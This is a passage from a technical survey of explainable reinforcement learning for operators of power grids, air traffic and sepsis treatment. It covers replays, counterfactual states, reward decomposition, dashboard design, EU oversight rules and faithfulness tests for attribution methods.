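The policy in step 3 can change the answer completely. Suppose a tank is 100 centimetres deep and the level stands at 90. The level falls by 1 centimetre a minute with the valve open and rises by 2 with it shut, and the agent keeps the valve open whenever the level is above 80. If the agent opens the valve at once, the level is 83 after seven minutes. If the replay forces the valve to stay shut for the first minute and the agent then opens it, the level ends at 86, so the decision seems to matter little. If the operator instead took over and kept the valve shut, the tank would be full after five minutes.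 Both replays are correct, but the operator will misread them unless the display states who acts after the first step.

Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem when they first tried selecting states in which the agent's action values differed widely. The car usually steered straight back to its original path, so the two trajectories looked almost the same. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of one. The length of the replay also matters, since a short run may end before any difference appears, and a long one increasingly reflects later events.

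Chance is another source of error, so a single video of a random process can mislead, however realistic it looks. The two sepsis doses discussed earlier have survival chances of 80% and 70%. If the program replays each dose only five times, the worse dose matches or beats the better one about half the time. With 1,000 replays of each, this almost never happens.

A replay under the agent's own policy simulates the same future that the action value Q(s, a) describes. If the replays run to the end of the task, their average discounted return approaches the true action value in that simulator, so developers can use it to check the agent's estimates. If the agent estimates a dose's value at 60 but thousands of accurate replays average 40, its estimate is too high.

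### Changing the state instead of the action

An operator may also ask what would have to be different for the agent to choose another action. To find out, the program keeps the agent unchanged and looks for a small change to the situation that changes the agent's choice. The changed situation is called a counterfactual state. For the valve controller in the previous section, with both inputs high, changing either the level or the inflow to normal would be enough to make the controller more likely to keep the valve shut. The operator can see from this that the controller responds to the combination of high inputs, which the Shapley bars did not show.

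The idea comes from programs that make one-off decisions. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns what to change in the application. They argue that this definition does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where an action is part of a sequence and depends on the agent's goals and plans. The advice is also less useful to an operator, who cannot make a patient younger to get a different dose. Still, knowing that a younger patient would have received a different dose may help her predict what the agent will do.

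When the agent's input is a handful of sensor readings, a program can search for such a state directly. Images are harder, because most changes to the pixels produce a picture that could never occur. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) treats the task as image translation, similar to turning the horses in a photograph into zebras. The method sorts screens from a video game into groups by the action the agent chooses. A neural network called the generator then learns to translate a screen from one group to another. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real screens from altered ones and to predict the agent's action. Training pushes the generator to produce screens that the discriminator classifies as real and as belonging to the target action. It also requires that translating a screen back restores the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

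In one example, an agent playing Pacman does not take the shortest path to a pill. The viewer cannot tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the path. In an altered version of the screen without the ghost, the agent takes the shortest path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

Huber and colleagues fed the altered screens back to five agents and counted how often each agent chose the target action. It did so in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the earlier method. The agents had five or six actions to choose from, so these rates are well above chance, but an operator would still receive a false explanation in 30% to 54% of cases. A dashboard could largely prevent this by running the agent on each altered state and discarding those where it doesn't choose the target action.

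Two features of the method may contribute to the failures. The generator learns from the discriminator's imitation of the agent rather than from the agent itself. The generator also produces only one frame, while the agents use the last four frames of the game to detect motion. For the test, the team copied the generated frame four times, so the agent's input showed no motion.

A counterfactual state doesn't require a forecast, so a poor world model doesn't affect it. Explanations from a reverse world model do depend on a learned model, which predicts what the world would have to look like for the agent to prefer a given alternative.

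### Splitting the expected return by aim

Reward decomposition explains an agent's choice in terms of the separate goals in its reward. For example, a valve controller's reward might have one part for safety and one for energy, and the agent would learn a separate action value for each.

| | Safety | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Hold it shut | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | +5 | −2 | +3 |

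Opening the valve scores 5 higher than holding on safety and 2 lower on energy, a net advantage of 3. The operator can see that the agent opens the valve for safety despite the energy penalty, and how close the decision was. Holding would have scored higher if the designers had given energy more than 2.5 times its present weight, as long as the agent's later actions stayed the same.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, write the total as a sum over the components c:

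Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

and explain a preference for action a₁ over a₂ by the differences

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Some agents have rewards with many components. The reward for the computer game Dota 2, for example, has more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to show why the agent prefers one action to another. Suppose opening the valve has advantages of 5 for safety, 3 for product quality and 1 for wear, and disadvantages of 6 for energy and 1 for noise. The program adds the advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed the total disadvantage of 7. It stops at safety and quality, which add up to 8. It then looks for the fewest disadvantages that show both advantages are needed. Energy is enough, because its 6 outweighs the 5 for safety alone, so the display can leave out wear and noise.

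The components only make sense together if they describe the same future. An earlier training method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), breaks this rule. After each step it moves the value of component c towards

r_c + γ max_a′ Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward just received for that component and s′ is the next state. The maximum means that every component assumes the agent will act for that component alone from then on. The safety value would assume that the agent later does whatever is safest, and the energy value that it does whatever is cheapest, although it cannot always do both.

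Juozapaitis and colleagues found a case of this error in a small grid world, where an agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The component values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the game. For walking into the wall, the gold component still included gold the agent could fetch later, and the treasure component was about as high as before, so their sum was more than the agent ever collected.

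Their own method first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state, and moves every component towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

All components then describe what the agent will do. If the agent stores the values in a table, they provably become correct under standard conditions. The proof does not cover neural networks, though the errors fell almost to zero in the grid world, where the exact values could be computed. A third method tested learns the values of the policy used in training, which includes random actions, so its bars can be wrong once the agent stops exploring. An operator cannot tell from the bars which method produced them. With an accurate simulator, developers can check the bars by replaying both actions and adding up each type of reward separately.

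Developers can also use the components to find faults in the reward. They often add small rewards to guide the agent during training. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, four of the eight components are such guides, including a penalty for high speed. If one of these regularly outweighs the reward for landing when the agent chooses an action, the developers have probably weighted it badly.

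Huber and colleagues point out that reward decomposition has to be part of the agent's design, whereas they can generate counterfactual states for a finished agent. Decomposition also needs a reward with several parts. The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival, so its breakdown would have only one bar. When the reward has several parts, the bars complement a replay, because they show why the agent expected one action to be better while the replay shows what that action leads to. Amitai and colleagues combined the two, and lay participants were better at judging the agents' priorities with both than with either alone.

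### Choosing which episodes to show

An operator who takes over a new agent needs an idea of its general behaviour before any particular decision comes up. Watching it work takes too long, since most of what it does is routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select clips automatically by looking for states in which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

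I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

For a driver, a motorway exit has high importance because missing it causes a long delay, while a turn in the city has low importance if the next one leads to the destination just as quickly.

The program runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a list of the most important states so far, replacing the least important when it finds a more important one. It also stores the steps before and after each state, because a single moment is hard to interpret. For the game Ms. Pacman, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps each. The clips can be very similar, for instance if they all show narrow escapes from ghosts. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, which leaves room for less dramatic situations.

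The importance formula overrates states in which one action is far worse than the others. If a pump has three settings with values of 50, 49 and −200, the state scores 250, although the only realistic choice is between the first two and it hardly matters which the agent picks. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure is unsuitable when there are many actions and the agent would never choose the worst. For its own summaries, COViz instead replays the chosen and the alternative action and compares the agent's value estimates for the states in which the two runs end.

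Both measures use the agent's own values, which matters more for finding faults. If an agent has never learned that a combination of pressure and temperature is dangerous, it will give all its actions similar values there, so the state will score close to zero and the summary will leave it out. The operator is then least likely to see the situations that the agent misjudges most. Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may overlook states that people consider important, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents. They also note that a summary should show how often each situation occurs, since viewers may otherwise give too much weight to a single event.

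Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole episodes instead of single states. They multiply the importance of each state by a second factor R and average the result over the T steps of the episode:

I_τ = (1/T) Σ_t [ max_a Q(s_t, a) − min_a Q(s_t, a) ] × R(s_t, a_t)

In the version that worked best, R is the value of the current state divided by the value of the episode's final state, a measure of progress towards the goal. The program takes the top-ranked episode, which has the best outcome. At each step of this episode, it forces a different action and lets the agent continue. If every alternative is worse, this counts as an explanation of why the agent took the original path.

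In Lunar Lander, the five top-ranked episodes had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. When the team ranked episodes by the HIGHLIGHTS measure alone, the top five had an average reward of 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. In a second task, the difference was tiny, at 68.8 steps against 70. The results also depend heavily on how R is scaled. Another version, which measured the same value estimates against a fixed range, was barely better than the HIGHLIGHTS measure in Lunar Lander.

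This method is less useful to an operator than to a developer. The team collected episodes throughout training, so much of the ranking consisted of separating good attempts from poor ones. Clifford F and colleagues concede that the method offers less insight into a fully trained agent, the kind an operator supervises, because nearly all of its episodes are of similar quality. The program also picks a successful episode before checking whether the actions in it were good, so the result shows the agent at its best and reveals little about the cases in which the operator would need to step in.

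### Replays from a learned model of patients

On the simulated highway, the same program runs the agent and produces the replays, so the replays are exact except for random variation. Simulators of tanks or power grids are approximations, but they rest on physical laws that also hold for actions nobody has tried. An operator can use them to see what would happen if she took an action she would never risk on the real system.

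Doctors have no comparable simulator for sepsis. The AI Clinician's transition probabilities come from hospital records, and in *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) examined replays generated from those probabilities. They rebuilt the agent from its published code with data from 20,090 admissions and simulated how patients would fare if doctors followed its advice. They looked for cases in which the agent recommended far more aggressive treatment than the doctors gave, or in which the model predicted a far better outcome than the patient had. They then compared the simulated courses with the patients' medical notes.

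One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors, and X-rays had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. Doctors most often gave patients in her state 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The agent recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor. Vasopressors work within about half an hour, but her simulated blood pressure barely changed at the next step.

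Another patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia and died of respiratory failure, but he survived in all five simulated courses. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model lacked information about underlying conditions such as his cancer. The replay therefore showed the prospects of an average patient with similar readings, and nothing on the screen would have shown that his were worse.

The team had picked these cases because they looked odd, so they then checked the whole dataset. The early discharges were common and came from how the records end. The data stop after 20 steps, even if the patient is still in intensive care. The original code then attaches the patient's survival or death within 90 days to the last step, as if the stay had ended there. The model does not account for how many steps have passed, so it spreads these artificial endings over the whole stay. As a result, a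 critically ill patient in the model has a moderate chance of leaving at any moment, even on the first day.

To rule out the agent's policy as the cause, Ji and colleagues also simulated the doctors' own policy, which should reproduce the records. Short stays were still too frequent. Komorowski and colleagues had earlier compared the average length of simulated and real courses, but averages can match even when the distributions differ. Overall mortality in that check also matched closely despite the problem.

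The high vasopressor doses may come from small samples. In the first patient's state, doctors had used the agent's preferred treatment six times, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the most common treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If the rare treatment had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time, so these records are weak evidence that it works better. The AI Clinician had excluded only treatments used fewer than five times. In the 100 states where doctors most rarely made the agent's choice, they had made it 6.4 times on average. In 99 of these states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor, but the agent recommended one in 87.

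The most implausible result is how often simulated patients leave while still on a vasopressor. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharge. Among the training records that end in survival, 4.9% end with a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% of the simulated courses. Part of this gap reflects the agent's preference for vasopressors rather than the model's error. The four-hour steps probably contribute too, because the data keep only the highest dose in each step, so a patient who needed the drug briefly at the start of a step appears to be on it until the end.

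These replays were valuable because clinicians could see that they were wrong. A replay in which a patient goes home on a vasopressor after four hours is obviously wrong, but a high action value alone would have made the dose look like a confident recommendation. However, the reviewers had the full medical notes and knew how each case had ended. A doctor on duty has neither, and many model errors will be less obvious than these.

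### Whether the model responds to treatment

A replay that compares two doses also needs a model whose forecasts respond correctly to the dose. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested whether knowing the treatment helps to predict the course of sepsis. They used hourly data from 33,779 patients and trained 81 neural networks to predict changes in three common measures of severity 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Some networks received the patient's state and the doses given over the following hours, some only the state and some only the doses.

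Adding the doses did not significantly improve the predictions. When the team gave the trained networks false doses, either zero for everyone or real doses shuffled at random, the typical error changed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This is a serious problem for a replay, because if a network predicts equally well with another patient's doses, its forecasts are of very little use to a doctor choosing between two doses.

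The drugs may still have an effect despite this result. Doctors adjust doses to keep patients stable, which can hide the effect in the records, much as a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature while the heater's output varies. Park and colleagues offer other explanations. Doctors may stay within a narrow range of safe doses that all lead to similar outcomes, and filling in missing data may have made patients look more alike than they were. The networks may also have failed to use the treatment information or needed more of it, such as data on antibiotics and ventilation. The team could not accurately predict doctors' doses from patients' states, so the doses did vary. They conclude that the variation was too small to produce measurable differences in outcome, but they call their results preliminary.

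Under any of these explanations, a learned model can illustrate the typical course of similar patients under the usual treatment, if its designers have dealt with problems such as the artificial endings, but it cannot establish what an unusual dose would do to a particular patient. Two nearly identical curves may mean that the dose doesn't matter or that the model ignores it, and the doctor cannot tell which from the screen. Developers can run the shuffled-dose test before they build the display. They can also show how many recorded cases support the first simulated step, which for the bypass patient would have been six.

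## How dashboards present explanations to operators

The methods described so far can produce dozens of attribution scores, several simulated runs and a breakdown of the reward for a single decision. Operators can't read all of this during a shift, so designers have to choose what to show on screen and when, and developers need very different screens from operators.

### Visual analysis tools for developers

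Most of the early interactive tools were for people who train agents. One of the first, *DQNViz*, by Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019), shows how a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every available action, learns the Atari game Breakout. A developer can start from a chart of the whole training run and narrow it to one stage, one game and then a short stretch of moves in which, for example, the paddle keeps shifting back and forth for no reason. Because the log doesn't change, she can study it for hours, form a theory about the fault, retrain the agent and compare the results.

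Saldanha (2019) noted in *ReLVis* that DQNViz is tied to a single environment with few possible actions, and built a tool for comparing many experiments with different training settings. Saulières describes most interfaces of this kind as debugging aids for experts. One of them, DRLViz, displays the agent's internal memory, which means little to anyone who did not build the network. PolicyExplainer is closer to what an operator could use because it answers "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" by listing the state features that influence the agent's choice, though this only works if those features mean something to the reader. According to *AutoDOViz* (2023), researchers writing about these tools acknowledge that non-experts find deep reinforcement-learning agents hard to interpret.

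### How long an operator has

Operators look at explanations while doing other tasks, often against a deadline. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, worked with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic to describe these deadlines. The paper defines the "last time to decide" as the latest moment an action can start and still take effect by the deadline.

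A display that a developer would consider fast can use up much of the time an operator has to make a decision. Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect automatically in 15 minutes, and the available remedy takes 10 minutes to work. The operator then has 5 minutes to decide. If the dashboard needs 2 minutes to compute a replay, she has 3 left to read it, compare it with her own plan and call a colleague.

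The time available for a decision also varies within one job. An air traffic supervisor decides how to divide the airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers. Mussi and colleagues report that she can plan for a military exercise one or two hours ahead, but has only minutes if a controller falls ill. A dashboard may therefore need to explain the same recommendation in detail when she has time to plan, and in a single line when she doesn't.

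### The air traffic requirements study

The German Aerospace Center wants to develop an AI "co-controller" for air traffic. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 publications, selected from 521 search results, to find out what its users would need. The researchers did not test any display with controllers, and many of the publications concern other fields, such as medicine and criminal investigation, so the results are best read as design advice that still needs testing.

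Research has found that end users mainly want to know why the system produced a particular result. People understand an explanation best when it compares one result with another, such as the recommended route with an alternative. Most attribution methods give end users far more detail than they need, so the level of detail should depend on the situation and how much attention the user can spare. Two publications call for answers within three to four seconds.

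Theis and colleagues also advise giving information in safety-critical work at conflict-free and less busy times, citing a single source. The advice makes sense for explanations that don't depend on current traffic, such as policy summaries or a replay of that morning's decisions. It cannot apply to the explanation of an urgent recommendation, which is useless once the conflict is over. Mussi and colleagues similarly suggest explaining how the system works to build the operator's mental model, while the display continuously updates whatever depends on the present situation.

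Causal information helps people decide in unfamiliar situations but, contrary to a common assumption among designers, it can make people with experience of the field less confident and less accurate. Operators almost always have such experience, so a display that helps students in an experiment could hinder operators.

Much of the review is about whether people accept a system, not whether they rely on it correctly. For example, it reports that people accept a system more readily if they learn that colleagues trust it, but that doesn't help an operator judge the current recommendation. According to the review, information about the system's limits and possible failures also increases acceptance. This information is more useful because operators can use it to decide when to be careful.

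### Choosing what the screen shows

The explanation that appears by default matters most, since an operator under pressure may never open another. Because people prefer explanations that contrast options, a short comparison of the recommended action with the most likely alternative is a good default. For the valve controller with two aims, this could be one line stating that opening the valve scores 5 points better on safety and 2 points worse on energy than keeping it shut. Attribution bars and replays can be one click away. Mussi and colleagues describe a scale of detail that runs from an executive overview at level 1 to detailed logs at level 6, and relate the level to the time available.

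If the screen lists inputs, the designer has to decide how many to show. A short list is easier to read but can mislead when several sensors measure the same thing. Suppose three identical pressure sensors share a Shapley value of 0.45, or 0.15 each, while temperature gets 0.25 and flow gets 0.20. A chart limited to the two longest bars shows temperature and flow, so the operator concludes that pressure hardly mattered, although it mattered most. Designers can avoid this by combining related inputs into one bar, and can add a last bar for everything the chart leaves out.

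A dashboard can present several plans for the operator to choose from, instead of one to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that does this and is already in use in the control room of a transmission grid operator. It proposes a set of plans to relieve overloaded lines within the next 24 hours and shows their advantages and disadvantages side by side. The plans come from an optimisation method that looks for good but dissimilar solutions, not from a reinforcement-learning agent, but the layout would suit an agent that ranks several actions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that evidence for and against each option reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they report no measurements of this. A list of plans also gives no protection against a danger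 that the optimiser failed to account for in all of them.

Uncertainty is harder to display. The review by Theis and colleagues found that error margins and confidence intervals help people accept results in high-stakes work, but that most people struggle with uncertain information. An agent's own action probabilities are a poor substitute for these measures. If a policy gives an action a probability of 0.9, the agent would choose that action in nine out of ten such situations, but an operator who sees "90%" next to a recommendation will probably misread it as the chance that the action is right. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list measures of uncertainty among the features that GridOptions still lacks.

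Designers must also decide whether the recommendation appears before or after the operator forms her own view. If it appears at once, she saves time but may only check the agent's plan without looking for a better one. If she enters her own plan first, any disagreement becomes visible, and the program can simulate and compare both plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose adding this option to GridOptions. Entering a plan takes time, so the option suits next-day planning better than an alarm that leaves her five minutes to respond.

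Finally, an explanation can be out of date by the time it appears, because it describes the state at the moment its computation began. If an agent updates its advice every 20 seconds and a replay takes 45 seconds to produce, the screen shows the current recommendation beside an explanation of one that is at least two updates old. When both recommendations are for the same action, the operator can't notice the mismatch. A dashboard can show the time of the state being explained and remove the explanation as soon as the recommendation changes. Methods that do most of their computation in advance, such as FastSVERL, reduce the delay.

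### The AI4REALNET interface

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, and its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who are members of the project, argue that control-room staff have to piece together information from many screens before making a decision. They propose "hypervision", a single interface that gathers current events and ranks the tasks that need attention, so that operators don't have to watch separate alarms.

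In *AINETUS*, Bessa shows the four main elements of the project's interface, InteractiveAI: a live, zoomable view of the network, a timeline of past steps and events, risk notifications, and suggestions from the agent that the operator can adopt. The software behind the interface includes reinforcement-learning agents, an explainability dashboard, and a program that tries to predict when an agent will fail. The failure prediction could be the most valuable part for an operator, because a warning about a particular case can help her decide whether to follow the agent in it.

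The project plans for three ways of sharing the work. In the first, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest actions, but people carry them out. In the second, people and the AI can both decide and act, and they learn from each other. In the third, the AI runs routine functions by itself, and the operator steps in after a fault. The operator therefore needs different explanations in different arrangements. In the first, the explanation supports a decision she is about to make, while in the third she needs a quick account of what the agent has already done before she can take over.

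CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official report for the year to September 2025, describes an interface that combines recommendations, visual context and performance indicators for robustness, transparency, explainability and usability. The same design works with three simulators, one for each sector, and the team has also developed "what-if" displays. Scores for robustness or explainability describe the system in general, so they are useful to whoever buys or approves it but do not help an operator decide whether to switch a line.

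The project has defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluation, and protocols to measure workload, trust and user experience. The report gives no results from operators for any of them. Bessa's slides scheduled integration of the components at RTE for April 2026, with further software releases up to March 2027.

### Asking questions through a language model

An operator using a dashboard with many explanation tools has to work out which one answers her question. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets her type the question instead. A language model called the coordinator reads the question and selects a tool and its settings. Ordinary program code then runs the tool on the agent, and a second language model, the explainer, explains the resulting charts in a short text.

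The tools resemble those in the previous two sections. They compute approximate Shapley values with a program called DeepSHAP, split the expected reward by time as well as by aim, and replay a different course of action. Kim and colleagues tested the system on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks, where an agent adjusts two pumps every 20 seconds to keep the lower tanks at their target levels.

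With 90 sample questions, the best coordinator chose the right type of tool in 97.5% of cases when its instructions included examples and 96.6% when they didn't. The smallest model did so in 88.7% and 85.0% of cases. These figures only measure whether the question reached the right tool. At 97.5%, about one question in 40 goes to the wrong type of tool and gets an answer to a different question, which may read as fluently as a correct answer.

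The replays accept vague requests, such as "more conservative". The coordinator translates the word into a number α, and the program smooths the original actions with it:

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

If the agent had raised a pump from 2 to 6 volts and kept it there, an α of 0.3 would give 3.2 volts at the first step and 4.04 at the second. The operator gets a concrete comparison without specifying voltages. However, the formula smooths actions that the agent chose for the original water levels. A cautious controller would respond to the levels that its own slower pumping produced, so the replay shows a delayed version of the agent's actions and may understate how well such a controller could perform.

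For requests such as "use an on-off controller instead", a language model writes the code for the new controller. A second model checks the code against the request, and a third suggests corrections if the code fails. The system allows up to ten attempts. With the correction step, it needed fewer attempts and failed less often. The same method rewrites the agent's reward function as separate parts. Developers could add a test that these parts sum to the original reward in every state, as they must.

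This ties the charts closely to the agent, but the text less so. The checking model examines the code but not the explainer's prose. The explainer also receives a description of the plant and an instruction to relate the results to how the plant works. When the explanation is that one pump reacts mainly to the level in a particular tank, the ranking comes from the Shapley values, but the physical reason may come from the description. An operator would then mistake a correct account of the plant for the agent's reason for acting. Kim and colleagues judged sample explanations themselves and found them accurate, but no operators took part.

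*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) gives the language model more freedom by letting it investigate a question over several rounds of simulation. In each round, the model sends a query to a simulator, receives a written description of what happened, and drafts an explanation. After the last round, it writes a final answer from everything it has collected, including its earlier drafts, so a misreading in the first round can carry over into that answer even if the simulations were correct. In both systems, an operator can check the explanation only if the screen also shows the runs or scores behind it.

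### What European rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

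The article does not prescribe attribution bars or any other type of explanation. A dashboard full of attribution bars would fall short if operators regularly misread them or if they appeared too late for an override to have any effect.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Article 14, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. These include agents that serve as safety components in electricity supply. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

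The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the same chapter of the Act. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until the authorities adopt it.

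EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how a system reaches its results. Its guidance uses "operational explainability" for explanations that serve end users, such as pilots and controllers, and distinguishes these from what engineers and accident investigators need. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context. It also asks for a workable human role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover from its failures. It warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough alone.

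## Tests of whether explanations match the agent

A heat map that looks convincing may still be wrong, because viewers judge it by what they would have looked at themselves. If an agent steers a car by a shadow at the edge of the image, a map that highlights the road will look better than one that highlights the shadow. Researchers therefore test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the agent's output. They remove inputs, scramble the agent's weights or alter its surroundings, and compare the effects with the explanation. These tests need no human subjects and can cover thousands of states, but each can miss certain errors.

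### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes inputs from highest score to lowest and records the probability of the agent's original action after each removal. If the scores are right, the probability falls quickly. The insertion test starts with all inputs removed and restores them in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under its probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

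When both inputs of the valve controller from the earlier sections are high, setting the tank level to normal lowers the probability of opening more than setting the inflow to normal, so an explanation that ranks the level first does better on both deletion and insertion. The test uses only the order of the scores. The occlusion scores and the Shapley values both rank the level first, so they get identical results, although an operator would make different forecasts from them. Like occlusion, the test also gives the controller combinations of readings that never occur in the tank's records.

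The results also depend on what replaces the missing inputs. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* reports insertion tests on 1,000 states from each of four games. Each test covered the whole screen and then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image. The paper omits deletion tests because they are too similar to how these methods compute their maps. In Pac-Man, with black pixels as the cover, SARFA's maps scored 1.70 for the chosen action's advantage over the others, against 0.06 for random maps. With randomly coloured pixels as the cover, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random maps −0.22. With this cover, random maps beat every method in two of the four games, though by small margins.

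When SARFA removed information with noise instead of black, it scored well on the test that used random colours but fell to about the level of random maps on the test that used black. A high score may therefore only mean that the explanation and the test remove information in the same way.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents VisionMask, a later method that learns to produce maps that do well on this kind of test. VisionMask is a neural network that outputs a separate mask for each possible action. The masks are contrastive: the mask for the chosen action should lead the agent to that action, and the masks for other actions should lead it away. Training also favours small masks and requires the rest of the image to leave the agent undecided.

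In Super Mario Bros., the agent chose its original action on 95.9% of the images masked by VisionMask, but on 16.9% of those masked using either SARFA's maps or those of Greydanus and colleagues. VisionMask's insertion score was 67.6, and the next best was 49.0. In a highway simulator, VisionMask scored 25.8 and SARFA scored 25.6.

The comparison favours VisionMask because it was trained directly to optimise what the first of these figures measures, whereas the older maps were not designed as masks. A trained mask can also create an artificial image that leads the agent to an action, without isolating the agent's real reason for it. The filling affected the scores here too. When VisionMask filled the hidden areas with black instead of the game's background, its insertion score fell from 67.5 to 51.7, but its deletion score improved from 20.4 to 16.8.

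### Measures that disagree

Even when removed inputs are replaced with the same values, two reasonable measures can give different explanations the best score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Sufficiency measures how well the output holds up when the model receives only the inputs the explanation lists. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when only those inputs are removed.

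Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favor different explanations. Suppose an agent that controls a vent has two identical pressure sensors and a thermometer. It opens the vent with probability 0.9 when it has the thermometer and at least one pressure sensor, 0.6 when it has only one or both pressure sensors, and 0.1 when it has only the thermometer. One explanation lists the first pressure sensor and another lists the thermometer. The first explanation does better on sufficiency, because the probability is 0.6 with that pressure sensor alone and 0.1 with the thermometer alone. The second does better on comprehensiveness, because removing the thermometer lowers the probability by 0.3, while removing one pressure sensor changes nothing.

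Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone who chooses a measure must justify it by the explanation's purpose. An operator who worries about a failing sensor needs the explanation that scores well on comprehensiveness. If she wants to know whether the pressure alone was enough reason to open the vent, sufficiency is the better measure.

Their third measure, infidelity, tests whether the scores predict the size of each change. It averages the squared difference between the predicted and the actual change, so lower is better. For the valve controller, the predictions are:

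| Inputs set to normal | Actual fall in probability | Predicted by occlusion | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Inflow | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

Which method looks more faithful depends on which input changes the tester chooses. If the test changes only one input at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.063. If it makes all three changes (each input alone and both together) equally often, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, at 0.042 against 0.083 for occlusion.

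According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the common test of whether scores add up to the total change in the output is too easy for methods whose scores add up by design, such as Shapley values.

Researchers have tried to avoid artificial inputs by removing the highest-scoring features and training a new model without them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reports that one such benchmark found several attribution methods performed close to random rankings. However, this result applies to the retrained model rather than the original, as with the retrained battery agents.

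### Scrambling the agent's weights

A randomisation check replaces the agent's network weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time starting from the output, and computes a new saliency map at each stage. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the agent learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the check for image classifiers in 2018 and found that some popular saliency methods failed it.

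Most of the methods in the Atari benchmark passed. The exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but the maps became much more sensitive when the team scored only the chosen action instead of adding up changes over all actions. This supports the criticism of such maps that led to SARFA.

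Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that highlighted the least important inputs would also pass, because its maps would change with the weights.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) combined several tests on agents that plan routes for delivery vehicles. Altering the stop with the highest attribution score changed the agent's next move in about half of all steps. For two network designs that represent the stops as a graph, this happened about four times as often as with random weights. For a third, plainer design, the rate fell only from 47% to 27% when random weights replaced the learned ones, so part of its attribution map reflects the structure of the network rather than what the agent learned.

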